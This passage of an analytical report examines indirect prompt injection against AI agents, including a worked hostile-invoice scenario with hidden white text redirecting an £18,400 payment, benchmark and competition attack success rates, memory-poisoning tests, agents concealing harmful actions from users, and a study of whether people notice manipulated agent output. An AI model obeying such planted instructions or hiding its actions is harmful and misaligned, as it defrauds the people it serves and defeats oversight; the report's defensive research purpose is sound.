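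All three can occur in one product. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an assistant to summarise incoming mail and chooses a ready-made extension that can also send it. A hostile email then makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. An extension that can only read mail would have prevented this. So would a read-only login, because the mail server would refuse to send. The developer could also keep the sending feature but require the user to press send. Nobody wanted the assistant to send mail in this case, so I think the first two options are better in principle than the third. I wouldn't prefer them if the assistant were meant to send mail.

 

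In its August list, OWASP (2026) ranks excessive agency third, up from sixth in the 2025 edition, and still ranks prompt injection first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's separate list for agents recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

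What counts as "excessive" depends on the job, however. A payment agent has to be able to pay, so it may be dangerous even if nothing about it is excessive. David C's test is what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, whatever the agent's job. With the payment agent's tools, the attacker could pay himself up to whatever limit the bank or the company's software enforces.

David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company would not let a stranger search its inbox, so an assistant that has just opened a stranger's email should not be able to search the inbox either. This would rule out many of the assistants that companies now buy. David C accepts that some systems may be unsuitable for LLMs if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

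Applying the test requires considering what an agent's tools can reach indirectly, as well as its listed permissions. A list of permissions for Cline's issue agent, for example, would not have included the publishing credentials that an attacker could reach through it.

### What the autonomy scales measure

Engineers have ranked automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for operating undersea equipment remotely and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Two recent scales for AI agents measure different things.

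NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* ranks systems by what determines their sequence of steps. At level 0, one request leads to one model call. At level 1, the software makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model's output can select a branch at points the developer set in advance. At level 3, the model can call tools in any order, revise its plan and repeat steps.

The scale is meant to help developers work out where hostile text can go. At level 1, a developer can trace the whole route and perhaps reorder the steps so that no outside text arrives before a sensitive action. At level 2 there are more routes, but the developer can still list them. At level 3, listing them soon becomes impractical. An agent that chooses among five tools has 25 possible sequences of two steps and almost 10 million sequences of ten. NVIDIA therefore recommends tracking whether a run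 has taken in untrusted data and, if it has, blocking sensitive tools or asking a person to authorise them again.

NVIDIA says that a higher autonomy level is not necessarily riskier, because most of the risk comes from the tools. If a system has no tool for sensitive actions, the main danger is misinformation, however complicated its workflow.

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same model, the same tools and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

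| Level | User's role | What happens to the research request |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | The user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
| **2** | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, but she can't edit its work directly |
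| **4** | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords, or for consent to consequential actions |
| **5** | Observer | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

The chance of detecting an injected claim in one of the sources differs at each level. An operator has probably opened the page herself and may notice that the summary doesn't match it. An approver may see only a question about the format of the finished report.

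The same product can rank very differently on the scales. A CV scorer that automatically rejects low scores makes one call to a model, so it is at NVIDIA's lowest level, but it gives people as little part in the decision as Feng and colleagues' highest level does. A coding agent that plans freely but asks before every command is at NVIDIA's highest level, though its user keeps much more control than an observer. The scales also use the same names for different roles. The "consultant" is the user in Feng and colleagues' scale but the AI in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces.

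Adding an approval step doesn't change an agent's level on NVIDIA's scale, although NVIDIA recommends such steps. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the level stays the same when a company adds a payment tool or connects the agent to email from strangers. Neither scale measures how much an agent reads, so an agent that handles one document a week can have the same level as one that handles 20,000 a night.

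Readers also can't infer much about the quality of supervision from an autonomy level. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve requests without reading them, and measuring how often employees notice a manipulated request takes experiments. They also count other AI agents as users, so an "approver" could be a second model that reads the same hostile invoice, which would be a much weaker safeguard than readers might expect from the word.

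### Does the agent's design weaken the model?

Besides the model and the attack, the software around the model may also affect *p*. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o on its own with a web agent built on the same model, giving both the same ten harmful requests. It tries each request three times, mostly on imitations of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn.

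The model on its own refused all 30 times. The web agent clearly refused only 16 times (53.3%). It went ahead without any refusal the other 14 times (46.7%) and completed the harmful task 10 times (33.3%). The paper's headline figure of 46.6% is therefore the share of attempts the agent did not refuse, which is higher than the share in which it completed the harmful task.

To find the cause, the researchers added the agent's components to the model one at a time.

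| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| **Model on its own** | 100% |
| **With the user's goal also in the system prompt** | 93.3% |
| **With actions generated step by step as well** | 73.3% |
| **With a record of past actions and web pages as well (the full agent)** | 53.3% |

Chiang and colleagues identify three factors: the user's goal in the system prompt, step-by-step action, and the agent's observations of its environment. The factors seem to work together, since step-by-step action made no difference until the goal was in the system prompt. With the goal there, the model refused 83.3% of the time when it planned all its actions in advance and 73.3% when it generated them one by one. The researchers suggest that a model may fail to recognise a harmful purpose when it deals with only one small step at a time. Refusals also rose by 13.3 percentage points when they stopped the agent from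 rephrasing the user's goal before acting on it.

With 30 attempts per set-up, the drop from 100% to 93.3% is a difference of two attempts, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the system prompt alone. The difference between 30 refusals and 16 is much harder to attribute to chance, though all the attempts came from only ten requests.

On real websites the agent clearly refused 10% of the time, but it completed only one harmful task in 30. The researchers think real pages were too complicated for it. This protection is unreliable because it disappears as agents get better at using websites, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

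The harmful requests in the experiment came from the user, so it tested jailbreaking, not instructions hidden in a page the agent reads. An injection may also ask for something that looks innocent, such as a payment to a new account, which a model has less reason to refuse than an openly harmful request. The results make it plausible that *p* is higher in an agent than in a chatbot with the same model, but they don't give its value.

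### One invoice in four deployments

Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's email account and sends a company an invoice for £18,400. The name, order number, amount and visible account number are correct. In white text on the white page, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives their own account number, and tells any AI system to use it without mentioning the change. Assume the injection works every time.

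An employee uploads the invoice to a chatbot and asks how much to pay, when and to which account. The answer gives the right amount and date but the attacker's account number. She may notice that it differs from the number on the invoice in front of her. If she doesn't, she still has to enter it in the payment system, which may warn her that it doesn't match the supplier's record.

An embedded feature summarises every invoice as it arrives, so the hidden text takes effect without anyone requesting a summary. The summary appears in the clerk's work software, and she may rely on it instead of opening the invoice. The feature satisfies the Rule of Two, but the attack still succeeds if she copies the account number from the summary.

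An agent that needs approval to make payments reads the invoice, updates the supplier's record and prepares the transfer. It asks the clerk to approve a payment of £18,400 to the supplier for a certain order. Everything in the request may be true except the destination account, which the screen might not show. A better screen would take the account number directly from the payment instruction and warn the clerk if it differs from the last one used.

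Even if she rejects the transfer, the attacker may still benefit, because the new account number is already in the supplier record. The company required approval for transfers but not for changes to supplier records. The payment for next month's genuine invoice could therefore go to the attacker without another injection. The most the agent completed was the change to the record, which it made before the approval step.

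An agent with no approval step makes the payment itself. A spending limit above £18,400 doesn't stop it, and neither does a list of permitted suppliers, because the supplier is on it. OpenAI describes a similar problem without an attacker, in which an invoice agent renews a lapsing subscription. The supplier and the amount are both permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract.

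| Deployment | What the injection achieves by itself | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | A wrong account number in an answer | The employee, then the payment system's checks |
| **Embedded summary** | A wrong account number beside every such invoice | The clerk, then the payment system's checks |
| **Agent with approval** | A changed supplier record and a prepared transfer | The clerk, if the request shows the new account |
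| **Agent without approval** | A completed transfer | Checks in the payment system or at the bank |

The agent that acts without approval can also repeat the mistake. If the hidden text includes instructions to change other suppliers' account numbers, and the agent's tools allow that, the attacker can receive their payments too. The company may not find out until the suppliers ask why it hasn't paid them.

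## How often are attacks attempted, and how often do they succeed?

To estimate its exposure, an organisation needs to know how often its systems will read hostile text and how often that text will work. Researchers have measured success rates far more thoroughly than the frequency of attempts, but the published rates are easy to misread. For one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, they range from 0.5% to 63%.

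*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that produced the lowest figure. The highest comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the competition, and is reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser.

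| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Public competition** | Successful attempts out of all attempts | 0.5% |
| **Public competition** | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| **Browser test, with new safeguards** | Successful attacks out of those the model met | 1.4% |
| **Browser test, model alone** | Successful attacks out of those the model met | 8.0% |
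| **Gray Swan benchmark** | Success with one attempt | 4.7% |
| **Gray Swan benchmark** | Success within ten attempts | 33.6% |
| **Gray Swan benchmark** | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

All seven figures can be correct, because they answer different questions.

### Attempts and scenarios

In the competition, 464 people tried to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The total includes practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by only the 67,634 submissions would give a success rate of 12.8%.

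The success rate per attempt also doesn't show how many different scenarios an attacker can exploit. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the competition, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. On a selected subset, a single query was enough to produce between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

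Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan benchmark had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attempt, so the later attempts are mostly against the hard ones.

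Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) show in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* how much an average can hide. They used AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks, and chose 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A model wrote and improved the attacks automatically. The researchers ran this process four times and tested each attack six times.

Against GPT-5, attacks written for one particular task succeeded 4.5% of the time on average, and general attacks meant to work on many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time. But the general attacks broke 30% of the pairs at least once, while the specific ones broke only about 14%. General attacks are therefore a bigger concern for a company whose agent does many different jobs. An attacker who knows exactly which job the agent will do might prefer a specific attack, since it works more reliably on the pairs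 it can break.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary email, because every attempt in the competition was hostile and most email isn't. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, information a real attacker often lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They warn, however, that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside items a day.

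### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses text written in advance, perhaps for a different model, while an adaptive attacker changes the text based on how the system responds. In an early US government test of agent hijacking, the success rate rose from 11% to 81% when the testers used new attacks, which suggests that the first figure was low as much because the attacks were old as because the model was strong.

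The same thing happened in 2026 with much stronger models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker out of cooperating AI agents and gave it up to 320 tries at each of 100 artificial scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which it succeeded.

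| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| **Kimi K3** | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| **GLM-5.3** | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 97% | 99% | 99% |

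Gemini 4 Argon would have appeared perfectly resistant if the researchers had tested it only against the weaker attacker. The defending model was the same in all three columns. A success rate therefore depends on the attackers available at the time of the test, and it can rise after a company has bought the product just because attackers have acquired a better model.

Hofer and colleagues found a similar effect with older models. Their general attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them and 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did.

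Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with the safeguards outside the model switched off. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure. They chose such goals to test whether the model follows instructions in outside text at all, without help from its training to avoid obvious harm. A model might refuse to empty a bank account but still record a blood pressure reading. For both reasons, the 34% is not an estimate of how often criminals could rob a user of Gemini 4 Argon.

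In a separate comparison, the researchers used malicious goals from AgentDojo and left the safeguards on. An attacker using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 tries. A different attacker with 150 tries succeeded against the same model in 89% of the artificial scenarios. The tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the safeguards, but they show how much the measured success rate can change with the test conditions.

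Weaker models take less effort to attack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small open-weight models in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Four kinds of fixed attack, used in 576 cases per model, hijacked the agents between 82% and 100% of the time. An organisation that runs a small model on its own computers to protect its data may be accepting a much higher risk of injection, unless it limits what the model can do.

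One of these nine models, Qwen3-4B, also appears in Hofer and colleagues' study. The fixed attacks hijacked it 96% of the time, and the automatically improved ones 45.2% of the time. Improved attacks should not succeed less often, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. Zhu and colleagues used only the banking tasks and changed parts of the benchmark, whereas Hofer and colleagues averaged over office work, banking, travel and Slack. Results may therefore not be comparable even when the model and benchmark are the same.

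### What counts as success

Some studies judge an attack's success by the text a model writes, and others by the actions an agent completes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) took the first approach, measuring how often injections affected compliance documents that a model generated. The success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 55.8%.

The average attack success rate against GPT-4o combines results that vary widely by kind of attack. Attempts to override its instructions succeeded 30% of the time, but attempts to falsify content succeeded in every trial. For a company that uses AI to write summaries or reports, the falsification result matters more than any measurement of unauthorised payments.

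An agent may also begin to obey an injection and then fail to carry it out. Hofer and colleagues used a model to judge, from the agent's first response, whether it intended to follow the planted instructions. AgentDojo's own code then checked whether the agent had carried them out, for instance by sending an email. When the model predicted success against GPT-5, the attack worked only 29.4% of the time, so relying on the model's judgment alone would have greatly overstated how often attacks succeed.

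The choice of scorer usually makes a smaller difference. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found that an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4% with the same model and attack.

The public competition had a stricter standard for success than most. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and also conceal it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the answer, so the attack success rate was 8.5%. A company that lost files in one of the other attempts would presumably still consider the attack successful.

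Success rates also leave out attacks that miss their goal but still keep the model from doing the user's task well. In *INFUSE*, attacks against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8.4% of the time, according to the AI judge, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed usefully fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a customer-service agent.

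A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In *INFUSE*, the rate was 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano and 26.3% for the larger GPT-5. A small model may resist an injection because it recognises it, or because it struggles with the attacker's task as much as with the user's. Gemma3-4B resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its ordinary tasks, and Hofer and colleagues suspect that it resisted them because it was less capable.

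### The same model in different software

Most of these tests use simulated tools, but *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the autonomous agent OpenClaw on a real server, with working email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet containing a small balance. The researchers controlled all the accounts, so no outsider could lose anything. They tried 169 attacks on the agent with each of five models. The attacks' goals included sending out private files, disabling the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

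An attack counted as successful only if the planted text affected the agent and the agent achieved the malicious goal. An AI judge assessed each case, and the researchers also checked for evidence such as sent emails or transaction records.

| Where the hostile text was | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group chat** | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
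| **Email** | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| **File on the server** | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| **Code repository** | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Tutorial on the web** | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| **All attacks** | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result to OpenClaw, which labeled messages from anyone in the group as the user's own before passing them to the model. A stranger only had to join the group and mention the agent. Switching to any of the other four models would not have made a company safer from this attack, because each model received the stranger's request as if the user had typed it.

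This fault also distorts the overall success rates. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Without them, the success rate against it would fall from 10.7% to 1.9%. The overall rates depend on how many attacks the researchers assigned to each channel, whereas a real attacker would use the group chat every time.

Some of the smaller differences mean little because the counts are so small. The 2% and 6% in the email row represent one and three successful attacks, and the repository row contains only four attacks per model. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the runs or calculate confidence intervals. They present the repository result as a warning of severe failures and decline to estimate how common such attacks are.

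A later experiment supports the point about software. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests injections that carry over from one session to another, for which Chu's survey had found no benchmark. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash inside two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Agents adopted the injected objective more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, by 12.50 percentage points with GPT-5 and 17.01 with Gemini. Switching models within the same system changed the rate by less than four points. An organisation that compares only models may therefore miss a larger difference in risk between agent systems.

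### What the newest system cards report

When developers release a model, they publish a system card with the results of their own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, which means the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Astra resisted direct injection in 99.99% of queries.

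That is a large improvement, but an attacker can make many queries. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 19% over 100 queries and 88% over 1,000. The real figures could well be lower, since repeated attempts tend to fail on the same hard cases. OpenAI also used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to both train and test Astra, so Astra may do less well against an attacker that uses different methods.

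Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more over Opus 4.8 than anything else in the company's tests of agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

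Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. They are also not a random sample of what attackers will do next year. The headline's "may have solved" seems premature, particularly after what happened to Gemini 4 Argon when the attacker improved.

Old tests are becoming less useful. OpenAI dropped two of its injection evaluations because nearly every recent model got nearly full marks. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an older benchmark for the same reason, and that the new one contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan has kept running its competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in software that customers use.

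### Chat, tool use, coding and browsing

Some sources report separate results for different kinds of work. The figures below include VentureBeat's for Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and in operating a graphical interface, along with those from the competition, the two system cards and Lee and colleagues' medical conversations.

| Test | Chat | Tool use | Coding | Browser or computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
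| **Competition, 13 models, per attempt** | – | 4.82% | 2.51% | 3.13% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt, no safeguards** | – | – | 0% | 17.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, within 200 attempts, no safeguards** | – | – | 0% | 78.6% |
| **Claude Opus 5, 129 browser scenarios** | – | – | – | 0% |
| **GPT-6 Astra, per query** | 0.01% (direct) | 0.21% (indirect) | – | – |
| **Medical advice, three small models, per conversation** | 94.4% | – | – | – |

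Figures in the same column can't be compared, and neither chat result is a general success rate for chatbots. The two results differ by a factor of more than 9,000, but one measures whether a new model let a user override its instructions, and the other measures whether three older, smaller models gave unsafe advice after software had altered a patient's message.

Comparisons along a row are safer but still imperfect, because the competition's 18 tool-use, 15 coding and 8 computer-use scenarios may not have been equally hard. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the models did well on coding partly because its scenarios resembled material from their safety training. Three of the models couldn't process images, so they took no part in the computer-use scenarios.

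Tool use was the weakest area for most models, but attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against Opus 4.5 (1.1% vs. 0.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% vs. 8.9%). A buyer therefore needs the result for the particular model and kind of work.

The Opus 4.6 figures are the strongest reason to separate the settings. A company could read "0% over 200 attempts" and deploy the same model to click through websites, where the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar difference for GPT-5.6, which rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content.

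### How many attacks are there?

Benchmarks measure what happens when a system encounters an attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks are attempted. The largest public search for real attacks is Google's scan of Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. Google found that malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were unsophisticated.

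Two dates are too few to establish a trend, but the number would triple in a year if it kept growing at the same rate. The count gives some indication of how much hostile text exists. It isn't evidence of how well that text works, because it doesn't show how many AI systems read the pages or whether any of them followed the instructions.

Scans of archived public web pages miss attacks that arrive by other routes, as in many of the best-known demonstrations. The attackers' text in EchoLeak arrived by email, and in the Slack case it was in a company's own workspace. Scans can also miss disguised attacks. The EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing their instructions to a human reader, and a web page that used the same method might not appear in any survey. Surveys could be finding mostly crude attacks partly because those are easier to detect.

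The security companies Forcepoint and Unit 42 have also looked for injections on the web, and Unit 42 describes one aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Zscaler found pages that tried to make agents send cryptocurrency. Microsoft's count of 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in chatbots' memories came from email traffic, which Common Crawl doesn't cover. These surveys show that people outside research laboratories are attempting attacks, but their numbers can't be meaningfully added together because the surveys cover different sources and different kinds of attack.

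Confirmed harm is much rarer than attempted attacks. The compromised release of Cline reached real users, but only indirect evidence connects it to prompt injection. Forever Security stopped the attack on its customer in time. Most of the other well-documented cases are demonstrations.

### Does the small number of incidents mean a small risk?

One explanation for the small number of victims is that prompt injection is not a very good way to commit crimes. Most of the injection text on the web is crude, and the newest models resist it well. A thief who wants a password can send an ordinary phishing email, or publish a fake chatbot as the attackers behind "Plus 5.6" did, without guessing what an AI system will read and which tools it has. Software makers have also patched many published flaws before anyone was known to have exploited them.

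The other explanation is that attackers have had few targets, and that attacks may go unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in some part of their business and 62% had at least begun experimenting with agents. An agent still being tested is less likely to have access to the payment system. The history of SQL injection fits this explanation, because attacks peaked only after vulnerable databases became common.

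Experiments provide good evidence that successful attacks can go unnoticed. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and attackers still succeeded against every model. In 55.71% of the eligible attacked runs in *MemHarmBench*, the agent adopted the injected objective and formally completed its task, with no anomaly in its sequence of actions. Dziemian and colleagues add that agents' logs are often too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

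When detection is poor, an absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. If victims noticed and reported one successful injection in 20, there would still be about a 51% chance that nobody had reported any after 13 successful attacks. The true reporting rate is unknown and surely varies. Someone will eventually notice that £18,400 is missing, but may never notice that an AI summary made a supplier's bid look slightly better than it was.

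The reassuring explanation seems right for crude, untargeted text that reaches one of the most resistant models. It is much less convincing for a small open-weight model, or for an attacker who has chosen a victim and can practise on a copy of the product. We can also conclude little from it about false answers, which leave fewer traces than stolen money.

Companies that run agents could help settle the disagreement by searching a sample of their logs for actions that no user requested, tracing each one to the text that caused it, and publishing the count even when it is zero. More benchmarks won't settle it, because their attacks are created for the test.

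## Do employees notice when the AI's account of their data has been manipulated?

The evidence so far suggests that employees usually don't notice. In the largest experiment, people working with a manipulated AI agent noticed something odd in about one task in twelve when their only warning was a notice at the start. That experiment has serious flaws, but smaller studies and records of how people approve agents' requests support the same conclusion. Noticing matters most when the AI gives a false answer, because the employee who reads it may be the only person able to catch it.

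### Why people check less after delegating

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. An employee may act on a false statement in an AI summary, such as a wrong account number, or miss a price increase that the summary leaves out. Even careful, skeptical employees check less when months of checking have taken time and found no errors, which makes them less likely to notice when an attacker manipulates a summary.

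Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are You Sure?* that people are less guarded with an AI agent than with a phishing email. An unsolicited email comes from outside, so the recipient naturally asks whether it is safe. An employee using an agent has started the exchange herself and wants her task finished, so she asks whether the work is done. When an attacker deceives the agent, she gets the falsehood from an assistant she chose to use.

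If a supplier emailed the clerk to announce a change of bank, she might recognise a common fraud and phone the supplier. But if her assistant takes the new account number from the invoice's hidden text and lists it among the payment details she asked for, she sees no announcement that might make her suspicious.

The argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it directly. They measured how often people missed an agent's manipulated output. Nobody received the same falsehoods by email, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed them more often in their own inbox.

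### Nine tasks with a manipulated agent

The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab and recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They removed 26 people for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers, which left 303. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, using realistic documents, mailboxes and code. The introduction encouraged participants to concentrate on the work.

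Every task contained an attack. Five used indirect injection, three tampered with what the agent remembered or retrieved, and one altered the description of a tool. The attacks had succeeded in 98.9% of trial runs with GPT-4o, so nearly every participant should have received a manipulated result.

The hiring task closely resembled David C's example of the CV with white text. Participants chose the best candidate from several CVs, one of which had instructions in an invisible layer. The instructions made the agent credit that candidate with a superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, which the job description listed as a priority.

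In the medical task, the agent wrote a report from a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question test for depression. Hidden text made it miscalculate the score and report a dangerously high risk for someone who was not severely depressed. The other injections put an odd spelling in a cover letter, distorted an assessment of a job applicant's code, and made an agent switch off its web search and invent citations.

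Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant worked with one of three warnings.

| Warning | How it worked | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| **Static disclaimer** | One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| **Persistent reminder** | An icon and a short warning with every answer | 20.0% |
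| **Interrupting alert** | A message that stopped the work until the user acknowledged it | 25.0% |

Far fewer could describe what the attacker had done. The paper's summary reports that 2.7% of users identified the attack, but this figure appears to cover only users who saw the static disclaimer. Among those who saw interrupting alerts, it was apparently 17.2%.

Participants rated the medical error as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in that task. They could presumably have caught the false score by opening the questionnaire and adding up nine small numbers.

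Their comments suggest how they missed the attack. One participant compared the first few results with the source and trusted the rest once those matched. Another looked for syntax errors and left the logic to the AI. Only 24% of the people shown the static disclaimer confirmed seeing it. The stronger warnings reassured some of those who missed the attack. An IT professional said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

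### What the percentages count

The 8.6% is almost certainly a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. Their results table lists 183 people in the static-disclaimer group, and 8.6% of 183 is 15.7 people. If each person did three tasks, the group did 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other results also fit whole numbers of tasks (36 of 180 with reminders and 45 of 180 with alerts).

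This also explains another table, in which 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The table probably counts everyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. Together, the 303 participants still missed about 86% of the manipulations.

A discrepancy in the group sizes is harder to explain. The paper reports randomly assigning 101 people to the static disclaimer, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. If about 80 people moved into the static group after assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable, and the warnings may not account for the whole difference between 8.6% and 25.0%.

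The figure for alerts may also overstate how many people noticed the manipulation, because someone who has just dismissed a message about suspicious output has a good reason to answer "yes" or "unsure" even if she saw nothing wrong herself. Every task contained an attack, so the researchers could not measure how often people would raise a false alarm about unmanipulated output. A real product would also have to recognise suspicious output before it could show the alert, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier.

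Employees might do better or worse than these participants. The Prolific users had nothing at stake beyond their fee of €9 an hour, and a manager who must work with the new recruit might read the CVs more closely. But a manager with 60 CVs and little time might not. The experiment may also have made noticing easier than it is at work. On the published form for the cover-letter task, participants reported what they had noticed and then learned that the content had been manipulated. Anyone who filled in such a form between tasks would have started the next one forewarned.

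### Did expertise help?

Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise were slightly less likely than the others to notice the manipulation under all three warnings. With the static disclaimer, 6.8% of the experts noticed it, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent has worked honestly.

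The differences are too small to establish that professionals notice less often than others. The 6.8% and 9.6% correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342, and chance could easily produce such a gap. Across all three warnings, the rates were about 12% and 15%. The most striking difference was in a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others, but 8.1% could be as few as three people out of 37. A fairer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

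"Expert" here also means an expert in computing. Only 24 of the 303 participants worked in healthcare, so the medical result is weak evidence of whether a psychiatrist would have caught the false depression score. Li and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds in medicine, human resources or finance.

People's opinions of their own carefulness were also a poor guide to whether they noticed attacks. Before the tasks, 75.9% said they often or always double-checked AI output, but they noticed 8.26% of the attacks, compared with 8.22% for everyone else. People who had little trust in the agent's output during a task noticed far more attacks than those who trusted it (23.19% against 7.02%). However, the sample form asked about trust after the task, so noticing the problem may have caused the distrust.

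### Advice that contradicts what people know

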